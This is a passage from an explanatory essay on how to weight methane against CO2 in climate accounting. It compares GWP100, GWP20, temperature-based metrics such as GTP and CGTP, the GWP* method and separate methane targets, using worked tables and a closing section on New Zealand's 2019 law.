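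The crossing point is forty years for fuel burned on a single day. It comes later for a plant that runs for decades, because the plant leaks new methane every year. An analyst therefore still has to decide whether to model one day's fuel, a plant's working life or a permanent switch from coal to gas.

A curve makes the remaining disagreement easier to see. Both sides of the shale gas dispute could accept the statement that gas is worse than coal for about 40 years and better after that, and then argue about whether the later gain is worth the earlier harm. The Environmental Defense Fund's *New paper quantifies what it will take to get sustained benefits* (2012) presented the method as a way to show these trade-offs in decisions about electricity and transport. The method is less useful for a treaty or a carbon market, which still needs a single number because a government can't add up its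 emissions with a curve or put one on an invoice.

### What the temperature record supports

Supporters of a higher methane weight can also cite the temperature record. In a test by Tanaka and colleagues, the methane weight that best fitted the record was 39, against a 100-year value of 23. But the 20-year value (GWP20) in the IPCC report they used was 62, which is even further from 39. For nitrous oxide, a long-lived gas that comes largely from fertilised soil, the best-fitting weight was 355, and no time horizon gives it a weight above 310. Its 100-year value was 296 and its 20-year value only 275, so a government that moved all its weights from 100 years to 20 would overshoot on methane and move further from the record on nitrous oxide.

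Part of the gap comes from modeling assumptions rather than the horizon. When Tanaka and colleagues put the IPCC's simpler assumptions into their model, the best weights for both gases fell. One of the most important assumptions was how much extra CO2 plants absorb as its concentration rises. If plants absorb less, CO2 stays in the air longer, which lowers the weights of the other gases.

The best weight also depends on the years tested, so 39 is the best weight for one particular period. For periods starting in 1890, methane's best weight falls as the period gets longer. For periods ending in 2000, it rises as the starting year gets later, because methane released shortly before the end date has had little time to break down.

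### Whether methane cuts would replace CO2 cuts

The most serious worry about GWP20 is that it would reward governments for cutting methane when they also need to cut CO2. Climate Analytics raised this worry about countries that trade one gas for the other, and the Clean Air Task Force describes the same danger for a global budget. Very deep methane cuts could keep CO2-equivalent emissions within the budget while temperatures still passed the target, because most of that methane would have broken down before temperatures peaked anyway.

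A higher weight can even lead to smaller methane cuts. The Clean Air Task Force notes that this can happen in a simple scheme with one target for all gases, where the cheapest cuts come first. Imagine a country that emits 1,000 tonnes of CO2 and 10 tonnes of methane, and can cut up to 5 tonnes of the methane more cheaply than any CO2. Its government promises to cut total CO2-equivalent emissions by 10% now and by 30% later. With the IPCC's 2013 weights, its obligations are:

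| | Weight of 28 (100 years) | Weight of 84 (20 years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting total, tonnes of CO2-equivalent | 1,280 | 1,840 |
| Methane cut to meet the 10% target | 4.6 tonnes | 2.2 tonnes |
| Methane cut to meet the 30% target | 5 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| CO2 cut to meet the 30% target | 244 tonnes | 132 tonnes |

Each tonne of methane counts for more under GWP20, so the government reaches its first target with less than half the methane cut it would need under the lower weight. By the second target it has used up its cheap methane cuts under either weight, but those cuts count for so much more under GWP20 that it needs to cut only about half as much CO2.

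Supporters of GWP20 can reasonably reply that a government can change the target along with the weight. In this example, raising the first target from 10% to 21% would bring the methane cut back to 4.6 tonnes. Whether governments would tighten their targets is a political question, and the example shows what happens if they don't. A government could also set separate targets for methane and CO2, as the Clean Air Task Force recommends, so that methane cuts could not offset CO2 emissions.

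Supporters can also point out that not every use of GWP20 involves trading. Howarth and colleagues used it to ask whether a country should build its energy system around shale gas, without offering credits to anyone. But some of the worry remains even without trading. A power company that could choose only between coal and very leaky gas would keep burning coal if it used GWP20. Coal would emit about 262 grams of CO2-equivalent per MJ of electricity, nearly all of it CO2, while gas would emit 100 grams of CO2 plus its leaks. The company would avoid some warming in the next few decades but leave much more CO2 in the air for centuries afterward.

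Fixing the leaks would avoid that choice, and the two sides of the shale gas dispute held similar views on it. The critics thought companies could fix the leaks fairly cheaply, and the original authors wanted rules requiring them to capture the gas. At a leak rate of 2.2%, gas-fired power has a smaller footprint than coal over either time horizon, though it still emits far too much CO2 to be more than a bridge fuel.

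## The case for weighting gases by the temperature they cause at a set date

The Paris Agreement sets limits on temperature, but the GWP compares gases by the heat they trap. In 2005 Keith Shine and three colleagues proposed a weight based on temperature. Their global temperature change potential (GTP) is the warming that a pulse of gas causes in one chosen year, divided by the warming from the same mass of CO2. Supporters argue that a government committed to keeping warming below a limit should judge each tonne of gas by the warming it adds when temperatures are close to that limit. Brazil has used the GTP in its climate reporting, and the Paris rules let countries report totals based on it as extra information.

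### From trapped heat to temperature

The definition is a ratio of two temperature changes:

GTP(H) = ΔT from methane after H years ÷ ΔT from CO2 after H years

ΔT is the rise in the average surface temperature H years after the release of one kilogram of gas. Scientists calculate it from the same radiative forcing that goes into the GWP, with one more step:

ΔT(H) = ∫₀ᴴ RF(t) × R(H − t) dt

R(s) is the warming that is left s years after a short burst of heating. If the planet never lost any heat, R would be constant and the GTP would equal the GWP. In reality R falls quickly. The usual way to estimate it is a model with two layers, one for the surface and one for the deep ocean. A version that comes close to the IPCC's 2021 results is:

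R(s) = 0.13 × e^(−s/3.4) + 0.0011 × e^(−s/285)

The first term describes the surface, which cools within a few years, and the second describes heat in the deep ocean, which takes centuries to fade. About 6% of the initial warming remains 10 years after a burst of heating, and about 1% remains after 20 years.

The GWP has what Shine calls a "strong memory" of short-lived gases, while the GTP has almost none. By the formula above, a methane pulse warms the planet most about six years after its release. After 100 years practically all the methane has gone and only about 4% of that peak warming remains, nearly all of it from heat in the deep ocean. The warming from a CO2 pulse, by contrast, stays roughly constant for a long time.

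So while methane's GWP falls over longer horizons because the total for CO2 keeps growing, its GTP falls because methane's own warming dies away.

Shine's team also proposed a version that compares steady emissions of two gases instead of single pulses. It gives almost the same weights as the GWP over long horizons, as the IPCC's *The Global Temperature Potential* (2007) notes, so adopting it would have changed little. "GTP" now normally means the pulse version.

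### How far apart the weights are

Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, the IPCC's latest assessment of metrics, give both weights for gases with very different lifetimes:

| Gas | Lifetime, years | GWP100 | GTP100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HFC-32, a refrigerant | 5.4 | 771 | 142 |
| Methane from fossil sources | 11.8 | 29.8 | 7.5 |
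| Methane from other sources | 11.8 | 27.0 | 4.7 |
| Nitrous oxide | 109 | 273 | 233 |
| PFC-14, an industrial gas | 50,000 | 7,380 | 9,055 |

Switching from GWP to GTP at 100 years makes little difference for nitrous oxide, which is still in the air after that time. HFC-32 and non-fossil methane lose more than four-fifths of their weight, while PFC-14 gains weight because it barely decays. For fossil methane, the gap between the metrics is proportionally almost as large at 50 years as at 100. Its 50-year GTP is 13.2. The IPCC's table has no 50-year GWP, but the CO2 decay curve that Tanaka and colleagues list gives a value of about 49.

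Whether methane is fossil also matters much more under the GTP. Fossil methane leaves behind CO2 that adds about 2.8 to its weight under either metric. That is 9% of its 100-year GWP but more than a third of its 100-year GTP.

### A fixed horizon or a fixed date

The 100-year GTP measures warming 100 years after a gas is released. For methane released in 2026 it measures warming in 2126, and for methane released in 2050 it measures warming in 2150. That is an odd way to pursue a temperature limit, because the year it measures keeps moving later.

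A government can instead fix the year, for example the year it expects temperatures to peak, and let the horizon shrink as that year approaches. Methane's weight then rises over time, because methane released shortly before the target year will still be near full effect, while most of the warming from much earlier releases will have passed.

The formula above gives these approximate weights for fossil methane:

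| Year of release | Weight if the target year is 2060 | Weight if the target year is 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 23 | 9 |
| 2040 | 53 | 10 |
| 2050 | 93 | 12 |

These figures use the IPCC's decay curve for CO2 and its 2021 values for methane's strength and lifetime, but leave out a small carbon-cycle feedback. The same method gives 7.8 at 100 years and 12.3 at 50, against the IPCC's 7.5 and 13.2, which is close enough to show the pattern.

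Suppose a gas company's pipelines leak 100 tonnes of methane a year, the company pays $50 per tonne of CO2-equivalent, and repairs would cost $200,000 a year.

- With a target year of 2060, the leak counts as 2,300 tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2026, and the company pays $115,000. It is cheaper to let the gas leak.
- In 2050 the same leak counts as 9,300 tonnes and costs $465,000. The company will have had a reason to repair the pipes since the mid-2030s, when the weight passed 40.
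- Under GWP100 the leak costs $149,000 every year, so the company never repairs it.

A rising weight therefore delays methane cuts, but it can also produce cuts that GWP100 never would. The delay matters only if people care about the temperature before 2060.

### Why a temperature goal favours a temperature weight

The case for the GTP is easiest to see in a trade between gases. Suppose a country cuts one tonne of fossil methane in 2026 and emits 29.8 extra tonnes of CO2 in return, as GWP100 allows. In 2100, the methane would have caused only as much warming as 9 tonnes of CO2, so the trade leaves the planet warmer that year by as much as 21 tonnes of CO2 would warm it. Under the GTP for 2100, the country could have emitted only 9 extra tonnes, and the trade would not have changed that year's temperature.

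GWP100 can also underweight methane. If temperatures peak in 2060, methane released in 2050 should have a weight of about 93, but GWP100 assigns it 29.8. A fixed weight gives too much credit for cutting methane early and too little for cutting it just before the peak.

Defenders of GWP100 can answer that it already approximates a temperature-based weighting by accident, because it roughly matches warming 20 to 40 years after release. The scientists who worked this out explain in a post on the climate news site Carbon Brief that its usefulness depends on when temperatures peak. If temperatures come close to their peak shortly after mid-century, as the Paris goal requires, GWP100 is a "rough-and-ready" guide to how much today's emissions matter for the peak. If temperatures keep climbing to the end of the century, it greatly overstates the importance of methane.

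The table of target-year weights is consistent with them. The methane weight for a 2060 target equals GWP100 for emissions in about 2030 and is much higher soon afterwards. So GWP100 is a fair substitute for the GTP for a few years if the world is on course to meet the Paris goals, but a poor one later or if the world is off course. This supports the GTP's basic logic, but it also means a government that switched now would gain less than the gap between 29.8 and 7.5 suggests.

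### Objections and replies

Many critics think the GTP adds uncertainty, because it depends on how the climate responds as well as on the gases. The IPCC's very likely range for the eventual warming from doubled CO2 is 2°C to 5°C. Ocean uptake matters most at long horizons, when nearly all that remains of methane's direct warming is heat returning from the deep ocean. Shine's team had trouble with this in 2005, when the pulse version they calculated from a very simple climate model agreed with a fuller model only for long-lived gases.

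The IPCC's 2021 ranges show how much this matters:

| | 100-year GWP | 100-year GTP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methane from fossil sources | 29.8 ± 11 (37%) | 7.5 ± 2.9 (39%) |
| Methane from other sources | 27.0 ± 11 (41%) | 4.7 ± 2.9 (62%) |

The extra uncertainty is small for fossil methane but much larger for methane from cattle and rice fields, whose true weight could be anywhere from 1.8 to 7.6. Supporters can reply that the GWP only keeps this uncertainty out of the published weight, since a government with a temperature goal still needs to know how much methane will warm the planet. That seems right, but a treaty also needs a number that governments won't want to reopen every time scientists revise their estimates of ocean heat uptake, and the GWP meets that need better.

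Choosing the date is a harder problem. In 2007 the IPCC accepted that the GTP gives equivalence at a chosen time, but noted that nobody had settled which time to use. The Paris Agreement has since set a temperature goal but no target year. The year warming peaks depends on how fast the world cuts emissions, so the countries using the weight also help determine the date used to calculate it. Moving the target year from 2060 to 2100 cuts the weight of methane released in 2026 from 23 to 9. Fixed-horizon GTPs are also more sensitive to the choice of horizon than GWPs. Lengthening the horizon from 20 to 100 years cuts fossil methane's GTP by a factor of about 7 and its GWP by a factor of 2.8.

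The weight can also change abruptly when governments replace a target year that is about to arrive. Just before 2060, a weight aimed at that year would be above 100. If governments then chose 2100 as their new target year, the weight would immediately drop to about 18, although the temperature limit would not have changed.

Supporters can answer that GWP100's 100-year horizon is no less arbitrary, and that an expected peak year is at least related to the goal. Governments could also agree on a rough date and update it on a schedule. Both replies have some force, but a company planning a pipeline would have to guess how the date will be revised as well as the future price of carbon.

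The GTP also does not count warming avoided before the chosen year. With a target year of 2100, it leaves out the 2030s, when methane released today does most of its damage to crops and to people in heatwaves. Some of that damage is permanent even if the temperature later falls. In 2007 the IPCC described the GTP as putting "much less emphasis" on near-term changes, which people who care mainly about peak temperature see as a strength.

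One reply is to add up the temperature change over all the years to the target, a measure called an integrated GTP. But under certain assumptions, equal GWPs can mean equal temperature change added up over time, so counting every year gives a weight close to the one the GTP was meant to replace. Governments could instead use the GTP for the peak and set a separate limit on how fast the planet warms. That would be more consistent, but they would no longer have a single number for both goals.

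### Comparing a lasting change with a single pulse

Many of these difficulties come from comparing a pulse of methane with a pulse of CO2, when the two affect temperature so differently. In 2020 Bill Collins, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, and colleagues proposed comparing a lasting change in the rate of methane emissions with a single pulse of CO2. They called the result the combined global temperature change potential (CGTP):

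CGTP(H) = ΔT after H years from 1 extra tonne of methane every year ÷ ΔT after H years from 1 tonne of CO2 released once

A steady source of methane adds little further warming after a few decades, so its effect comes to resemble the nearly constant temperature rise from a pulse of CO2. The ratio between the two effects therefore depends much less on the year chosen for the comparison. For fossil methane, Forster and colleagues put the CGTP at 2,823 over 50 years and 3,531 over 100, an increase of 25%, while the ordinary GTP falls by more than 40% over the same interval.

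The CGTP is measured in years because it divides tonnes of CO2 by tonnes of methane per year. It is closely related to the ordinary GTP because a lasting emission is a series of yearly pulses, and its warming in year 50 is the sum of the warming left from each. Dividing the CGTP of 2,823 by 50 gives 56, the average weight of those pulses. The ordinary 50-year GTP, 13.2, is the weight of the oldest pulse alone.

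Collins and Frame (2021), in *Emission metrics in WG I*, slides on the IPCC's findings, applied this to a permanent cut of 50 million tonnes of methane a year, with the CGTP rounded to 3,000. They compared three countries:

| Country | What it cuts | Effect after 100 years | Effect on peak warming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 million tonnes of methane every year | similar | similar to Y |
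| X (equal to A under GWP100) | 1,350 million tonnes of CO2 every year | similar | smaller |
| Y (equal to A under the CGTP) | 150 billion tonnes of CO2, once | similar | similar to A |

Country X ends up in the same place because its yearly cuts add up to 135 billion tonnes over a century, but by year 20 it has avoided only 27 billion tonnes. The slides' comparison therefore supports GWP100 for a steady change over 100 years but counts against it for a peak that comes within a few decades. IPCC representatives also told governments in 2023 that, over a century, GWP100 is "not inconsistent" with the newer metrics for a steady change, according to the UNFCCC's *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023).

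The differences are clearest when methane emissions fall. Forster and colleagues converted past and projected methane emissions into running totals of CO2-equivalent and compared them with temperatures from a climate model. Totals based on GWP100 matched well while emissions rose, but kept climbing when emissions fell, even though methane's contribution to warming was shrinking. Totals based on the 100-year GTP were too low throughout. The CGTP followed the temperature more closely, as did GWP*, a related method based on how emissions changed over the previous 20 years. Forster and colleagues caution that the GWP and GTP were not designed for running totals, so this test favours the newer metrics.

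One practical problem with the CGTP is that it applies to a change in emissions, so someone has to choose the past level to measure from. Another is that it assumes the change is permanent. A company that stops a methane leak of one tonne a year could sell the right to emit about 3,000 tonnes of CO2 at once. If the leak starts again ten years later, the methane will soon be warming the planet as before, and the CO2 will still be in the air.

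## The case for counting changes in methane emissions

The CGTP compares a lasting change in methane emissions with a single release of CO2. Myles Allen, a physicist at the University of Oxford, and his colleagues use the same comparison for yearly emissions accounts, in a method called GWP*. It applies the ordinary 100-year weight mainly to the change in a source's methane emissions over the previous 20 years. A cattle herd that has stayed the same size for decades counts for little, a new gas field counts for a great deal, and a herd that has shrunk by a fifth over that time gets a negative figure.

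### Why a steady source resembles a single release

A steady methane source raises the temperature and then holds it roughly level, much as a single release of CO2 does, whereas a steady CO2 source keeps adding to the warming. In *New use of global warming potentials to compare cumulative and short-lived climate pollutants*, Allen, Fuglestvedt, Shine and colleagues (2016) therefore equated a permanent rise in the rate of methane emissions with a one-off release of CO2.

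The similarity is only approximate. The deep ocean takes centuries to warm fully after heating increases, so the temperature keeps rising slowly after the amount of methane in the air has levelled off. The same delay follows a release of CO2, but the ocean also keeps absorbing CO2, which roughly cancels the delayed warming.

### The formula and its coefficients

A source that emits one tonne of methane a year emits 100 tonnes in a century. At a GWP100 of 28, the IPCC's 2013 value, that counts as 2,800 tonnes of CO2. GWP* gives the same total but counts it all at the start, so a permanent increase of one tonne a year is treated as a single release of 2,800 tonnes of CO2.

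Allen, Shine and colleagues (2018), in *A solution to the misrepresentations of CO2-equivalent emissions of short-lived climate pollutants*, spread that release over 20 years. Without this step, the yearly figures would jump with every small change in emissions, and they would run ahead of the temperature. The simple formula is:

E*(t) = GWP × H × [E(t) − E(t − 20)] ÷ 20

E(t) is the methane emitted in year t, and E*(t) is the amount of CO2 that would have about the same effect on temperature. With a time horizon H of 100 years, E*(t) is 5 × GWP × the change in annual methane emissions over 20 years.

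The choice of time horizon matters less when counting changes in methane emissions, because this method multiplies the GWP by the horizon. A longer horizon comes with a lower GWP, and Allen and colleagues point out that the two offset each other once the horizon is much longer than methane's lifetime. The IPCC's 2021 values for non-fossil methane partly support this. Between horizons of 100 and 500 years, the GWP falls by almost three quarters, while its product with the horizon rises by a third, from 2,700 to 3,600. At 20 years the product is only about 1,600, so a short horizon would not work.

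Because the simple formula ignores the slow response of the ocean, it gives a steady source a value of zero and exaggerates the cooling from falling emissions. In *Improved calculation of warming-equivalent emissions for short-lived climate pollutants*, Cain, Lynch and colleagues (2019) added a second term that depends on the level of emissions. They set the weights of the two terms by fitting the formula to the methane warming that a climate model produced for 1900 to 2100 under three standard emission scenarios. The best weight for the new term was 0.32, 0.20 and 0.23 in the three scenarios, and they used the average, 0.25.

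Smith, Cain and Allen (2021), in *Further improvement of warming-equivalent emissions calculation*, reached the same form without using temperatures. They looked for the series of CO2 emissions that would cause the same radiative forcing over time as the methane. Their version is:

E*(t) = g × GWP × ((1 − s) × H × [E(t) − E(t − 20)] ÷ 20 + s × E(t))

| Symbol | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
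| GWP | 28 | Methane's ordinary 100-year weight |
| H | 100 years | The horizon of that weight |
| 20 | years | The period over which the formula measures the change and spreads its effect |
| 1 − s | 0.75 | The share for the fast response of the air and upper ocean to a change in emissions |
| s | 0.25 | The share for the slow response of the deep ocean, which depends on the level of emissions |
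| g | 1.13 | A correction for the slow fading of CO2's own forcing, which the 2019 version left out |

The value of g follows from s by a formula, so nobody has to choose it. Smith and colleagues themselves call it debatable whether corrections of around 10% are worth the extra complexity. When the terms are multiplied out, the revised formula needs only two figures from an emissions inventory:

E*(t) = 4.53 × GWP × E(t) − 4.25 × GWP × E(t − 20)

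The 4.53 is 1.13 × (0.75 × 100 ÷ 20 + 0.25), and the 4.25 is 1.13 × 0.75 × 100 ÷ 20, apart from rounding. The formula counts this year's methane at about four and a half times its GWP100 value because methane's early heating is strong. Twenty years later, the formula subtracts most of that amount because most of the gas has gone by then. A source with constant emissions is therefore counted each year at 0.28 times its GWP100 value, the difference between the two numbers.

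Smith and colleagues also give the formula per tonne of methane, as 128 × E(t) − 120 × E(t − 20). A weight of exactly 28 would give coefficients of 127 and 119. *Ensuring that offsets and other internationally transferred mitigation outcomes contribute effectively*, a paper on carbon credits, uses the published pair with a weight of 28.4.

### Three emitters

Take three countries, each with a different history. One has emitted 1 million tonnes (Mt) of methane a year for decades. Another has just started and also emits 1 Mt. The last has cut its emissions from 1 Mt to 0.8 Mt over 20 years. In Mt of CO2 a year, with a weight of 28, the methods give:

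| Emitter | GWP100 | GWP*, 2018 | GWP*, 2019 | GWP*, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady at 1 Mt | 28 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| New, at 1 Mt | 28 | 140 | 112 | 127 |
| Down from 1 Mt to 0.8 Mt | 22 | −28 | −15 | −18 |

The published coefficients of 128 and 120 give 8, 128 and −18, which supports the last column. Changing the version of the formula affects the results somewhat, mostly for the falling emitter, but much less than switching between GWP100 and GWP*.

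GWP100 treats the steady country and the new one alike. The IPCC's 2021 report found that GWP100 overstates the temperature effect of constant methane emissions by a factor of 3 to 4 over 20 years, and understates the effect of a new source by a factor of 4 to 5 over the 20 years after it starts. The corresponding ratios in the table are 3.6 and 4.5.

The GWP* figures for a changing source are temporary. The new emitter's figure drops from 127 to 8 after 20 years. The figure for the country that cut its methane rises from −18 to about +6 if the country stays at 0.8 Mt for another 20 years. A steady emitter has to keep cutting its emissions by about 0.3% a year to hold its figure at zero, going from 1 Mt to 0.94 Mt over 20 years.

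Cumulative CO2-equivalent emissions under GWP* are close to the CGTP. With the IPCC's 2021 weight for fossil methane, 29.8, the GWP* total for a new source of one tonne a year is about 2,950 tonnes of CO2 after 50 years and 3,370 after 100. The CGTP gives 2,823 and 3,531, within 5% of those totals. The two methods differ more when emissions rise and then fall, because the CGTP assumes that each change affects the temperature at once, so the warming calculated with it peaks too early.

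### Tests against modelled temperatures

Lynch and colleagues tested both methods in a simple climate model called FaIR, on a set of hypothetical emission paths that were mostly variations on their steady source of 4 Mt of methane a year. For each path they added up the CO2-equivalents year by year and multiplied the total by 0.4°C per trillion tonnes, the warming that CO2 causes in the same model. If the CO2-equivalents behave like CO2, the result should follow the modelled temperature. They used the 2019 version of GWP*.

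| Methane emissions | Modelled temperature | GWP100 | GWP* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start, then stay level for 200 years | Rises fast, then slowly | Rises at a constant rate | Right shape, slightly too low |
| Level for 50 years, then fall to zero over 50 | Rises, then falls | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls |
| Fall by 0.3% a year after a long level period | Almost flat | Keeps rising | Flat |
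| Grow by the same amount each year | Rises | Too high | Too low over 50 years, closer later |

GWP100 gets the direction of the temperature effect wrong when methane emissions fall, because any positive weight on a positive emission gives a positive total. A 20-year horizon or a GTP would have the same fault. GWP100 does well only for a new source that has emitted at a constant rate for about 100 years, a case in which Collins and Frame also found that it does well.

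Lynch and colleagues also simulated a world that emits both gases and stops one in year 50 and the other in year 100. Total emissions measured with GWP100 are the same in either order. In the model, stopping methane first brings a large early drop in temperature, but stopping CO2 first leaves the planet permanently cooler, and the GWP* totals reproduce both results. This matters for the common argument that methane cuts "buy time" for CO2 cuts, because delaying CO2 cuts adds permanent warming that later methane cuts could not prevent.

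In the 2018 paper, Allen and colleagues tested several ways of counting real emissions against their estimates of how much warming each region of the world had caused. Annual GWP100 emissions typically misjudged a region's contribution by 36%. Adding up GWP100 emissions since the 18th century reduced the error to 9%, and GWP* reduced it to 2%. Most of the improvement came from counting past emissions, because CO2 dominates the emissions history of many regions.

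These results are strong evidence that one line of arithmetic can imitate a simple climate model, but weaker evidence about the climate, because Cain and colleagues fitted the 2019 coefficients to temperatures from FaIR, and Lynch and colleagues then tested them in the same model. When Cain and colleagues varied the model's assumptions about the deep ocean and the climate's sensitivity, the yearly cut in methane emissions needed to hold its warming constant ranged from 0.06% to 0.55%. They also left out some feedbacks, such as thawing permafrost, and for that reason think the method best suits ambitious scenarios. However, the IPCC comparison by Forster and colleagues is consistent with these results.

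### Whether GWP* is a metric at all

Meinshausen and Nicholls (2022), in *GWP\* is a model, not a metric*, accept nearly all of this. They call GWP* an excellent model for turning a series of emissions into a temperature, but object that a metric has other purposes. It should put gases on a common scale, measure the effect of emitting one more tonne, give governments a signal steady enough to guide policy, fit existing rules and be simple for non-specialists. They think GWP* can do only the first of these.

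The GWP* figure is unsteady because the formula treats each change in methane emissions as if it will last a century. If the steady emitter in the example emits 5% more in one unusual year, its GWP100 figure rises by 5%, but its GWP* figure goes from 8 to 14. Meinshausen and Nicholls calculate that New Zealand's total emissions would have fallen by 29% between 1986 and 1989 under the revised formula, while the GWP total rose by 1.5%. A government could miss its target one year and easily beat it a few years later without taking any action.

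They also argue that GWP* can give a year's emissions the wrong sign. Emitting methane always warms the planet compared with not emitting it, yet the country that emits 0.8 Mt in the example gets −18, because the warming from its earlier emissions is fading. A tonne of methane also counts as 8 tonnes of CO2 when the steady emitter releases it and 127 when the new one does. Meinshausen and Nicholls think that a country's history should be taken into account in its target, not in the metric, and other critics object that including it in the metric amounts to grandfathering.

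The developers of GWP* do not dispute the description. Three months before the objection appeared, Cain, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Methane and the Paris Agreement temperature goals* that GWP* is "effectively a simple climate model in a single equation". They argue that a temperature goal calls for such a model. According to the 2019 paper, the purpose is to find the CO2 emissions that would change the temperature in the same way as the methane did. A country whose methane emissions have fallen by a fifth is cooling the planet relative to today, and a positive CO2-equivalent figure would hide that.

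The two sides of the dispute over the wrong sign are partly talking about different quantities. If the country in the example had emitted nothing that year, its figure would have been −120 Mt. Emitting 0.8 Mt raised the figure by 102 Mt, to −18 Mt, so each extra tonne still counts heavily against it. The −18 Mt is misleading only if somebody takes it for the effect of that year's methane. The sign is still a problem when money is involved. According to the paper on carbon credits, a single tonne of methane counts as 128 tonnes of CO2 in the year of release and as a removal of 120 tonnes 20 years later. A carbon tax on that basis would charge a company for 128 tonnes and owe it a refund for 120 two decades later, when the company might no longer exist.

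The criticism that the results are unsteady has no such answer. Allen and colleagues chose the 20-year interval to smooth the figures, and they note that it affects the yearly fluctuations but not the running total. That is enough for estimating warming over decades, but it does not help a regulator who has to decide how many permits a company owes for last year.

### What its developers would and would not use it for

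Most of the recommended uses of GWP* involve totals over long periods. Allen and Cain propose it for talks on how countries should share the burden, for policy in sectors such as agriculture, and for the five-yearly stocktakes of governments' progress under the Paris Agreement. Cain and colleagues add long-term national strategies and national pledges. Allen and colleagues calculated in 2018 that the pledges then in force would cut the rate of warming from CO2, methane and nitrous oxide in 2030 by 28% compared with no policy. Under GWP100, the same pledges amounted to an 18% cut in emissions, a figure with no clear link to temperature.

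Pledges are the most contested item on that list. Meinshausen and Nicholls say that 191 countries would have to redo theirs, because trends under GWP* often differ from those under GWP100 by 50% or more. "Net zero" would also change meaning. Net-zero emissions of all gases under GWP100 would slowly cool the planet, while net zero under GWP* would only hold the temperature at its peak.

GWP* can also be used for offsets, though it makes them harder to sell. Under GWP100, a company can offset 1,000 tonnes of CO2 by cutting 36 tonnes of methane once. Under GWP* it needs a cut of 7.8 tonnes now, 7.3 tonnes in year 20, 6.9 in year 40 and so on, because the CO2 stays in the atmosphere. The total cut over a century is about the same, but the buyer has to trust the seller for much longer.

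The developers also warn that the low figure for steady methane does not justify a lower fixed weight, because emissions are rarely steady, and the rate term dominates when they change. They would keep the GWP100 values for nitrous oxide and other long-lived gases. Where precision matters, Lynch and colleagues would sometimes prefer a full climate model. A figure of zero does not mean that a source is harmless. Allen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a constant high level of methane may still be responsible for much of the warming so far and may offer a good opportunity for cuts.

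In the 22 scenarios meeting the 1.5°C goal that Cain and colleagues examined in 2021, methane emissions typically fall by 57% to 65% between 2020 and 2100, which lowers the temperature by about 0.14°C. A country that aims only for a GWP* figure of zero gives up its share of that cooling. Lynch and colleagues accept that long-standing methane emitters could be held responsible for cutting further, but add that CO2 emitters would then also have to answer for their past warming by removing CO2 from the air.

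Much of the recent argument is about farming, where methane emissions from cattle are often nearly steady. In *Climate metrics for ruminant livestock*, a 2018 briefing updated in 2022, Allen, Lynch and colleagues tell farmers that rising methane emissions cause very substantial warming and constant ones relatively little. Critics of GWP* may hold it against Allen that he led a methane report for the meat-industry body Beef + Lamb. But in *Methane, meat and metrics*, he and Godfray see a strong case for paying farmers to keep smaller herds, a policy livestock lobbies don't usually ask for.

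Researchers outside the original group have applied the method to livestock. *CO2 removal to reach net zero warming of global methane*, a 2025 study, compares the two metrics under the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization's scenarios for 2050. It finds that they lead to different climate strategies, and recommends GWP* for judging the effect of short-lived gases. Mark Howden, an Australian climate scientist, agrees on the physics. In DairyReporter's *Methane emissions don't need to hit net zero to avert climate crisis* (2025), he says that methane emissions have to fall very significantly but not necessarily to zero. But he wants governments to keep GWP100 as their common metric rather than switch to GWP*.

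## The case for separate methane targets, as in New Zealand

A government can also do without an exchange rate by setting one target for methane, in tonnes of methane, and another for CO2 and the other long-lived gases. A cut in one doesn't count towards the other. New Zealand has had such a split-gas target in law since 2019.

The argument for separate targets is that the two gases require different cuts. To stop adding warming, a country has to bring its CO2 emissions to net zero but only has to lower its methane emissions slowly, and no single percentage describes both tasks. With two targets, anyone can see how much of each gas a country plans to emit, and nobody has to defend 28, 84 or any other weight for methane. However, the country can no longer make up for smaller cuts in one gas with larger cuts in the other.

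### What opponents in the metrics dispute agree on

Researchers who disagree about metrics at least support separate reporting. *Indicate separate contributions of long-lived and short-lived greenhouse gases in emission targets* (Allen, Peters and colleagues, 2022) is a joint statement with 33 signatories. They include Allen, Cain and Lynch, who developed GWP\*; Joeri Rogelj, who had criticised its use for single countries; and Ilissa Ocko, whose team proposed reporting GWP20 beside GWP100.

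They asked governments and companies to keep their totals in CO2-equivalent but to add how much of each total comes from long-lived gases, mainly CO2 and nitrous oxide, and how much from short-lived ones such as methane. Governments already report past emissions gas by gas under the Paris rules, but their targets for future emissions are almost always a single total, and the same total can lead to different temperatures depending on the mix of gases.

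The reason is in their formula for warming over a few decades. With the ratios they give, it simplifies to:

warming ≈ k × (L × T + 90 × change in S + 0.25 × S × T)

L and S are the average yearly emissions of long-lived and short-lived gases, both in CO2-equivalent under GWP100. T is the number of years, and k is the warming from one tonne of CO2. As under GWP\*, a constant flow of methane has little effect on the result compared with the large effect of a change in the flow.

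Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2-equivalent a year and promises to halve that over 25 years, in a straight line. It could keep the promise in at least two ways:

| Mt of CO2-equivalent a year | Plan A | Plan B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-lived gases | 60 → 10 | 60 → 30 |
| Methane | 40 → 40 | 40 → 20 |
| Total | 100 → 50 | 100 → 50 |
| Effect on temperature after 25 years, as a single release of CO2 | +1,125 Mt | −490 Mt |

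Both plans meet the target, but plan A warms the planet and plan B cools it. If emissions then stay level, plan B adds more warming each year because it emits more CO2, and after roughly another century it has warmed the planet more than plan A. A voter who sees only the 50% target can't tell which outcome the government has promised.

The statement proposes less than New Zealand's law requires. It would leave existing pledges unchanged and would not forbid trading between the gases. Allen and colleagues also say that they still disagree about how to set fair targets for individual emitters, and that physical science alone can't determine whether a target is adequate. New Zealand's experience supports that last point.

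### The 2019 law

Most of New Zealand's methane comes from the digestion of cattle and sheep, and livestock methane makes up more than 40% of the country's greenhouse gas emissions. The Zero Carbon Act of 2019 set a separate target for biogenic methane (methane from farming and waste). These emissions had to fall 10% below their 2017 level by 2030, and 24% to 47% below it by 2050. All other greenhouse gases had to reach net zero by 2050. Because they include nitrous oxide from farm soils, GWP100 is still used to compare gases within the net-zero target.

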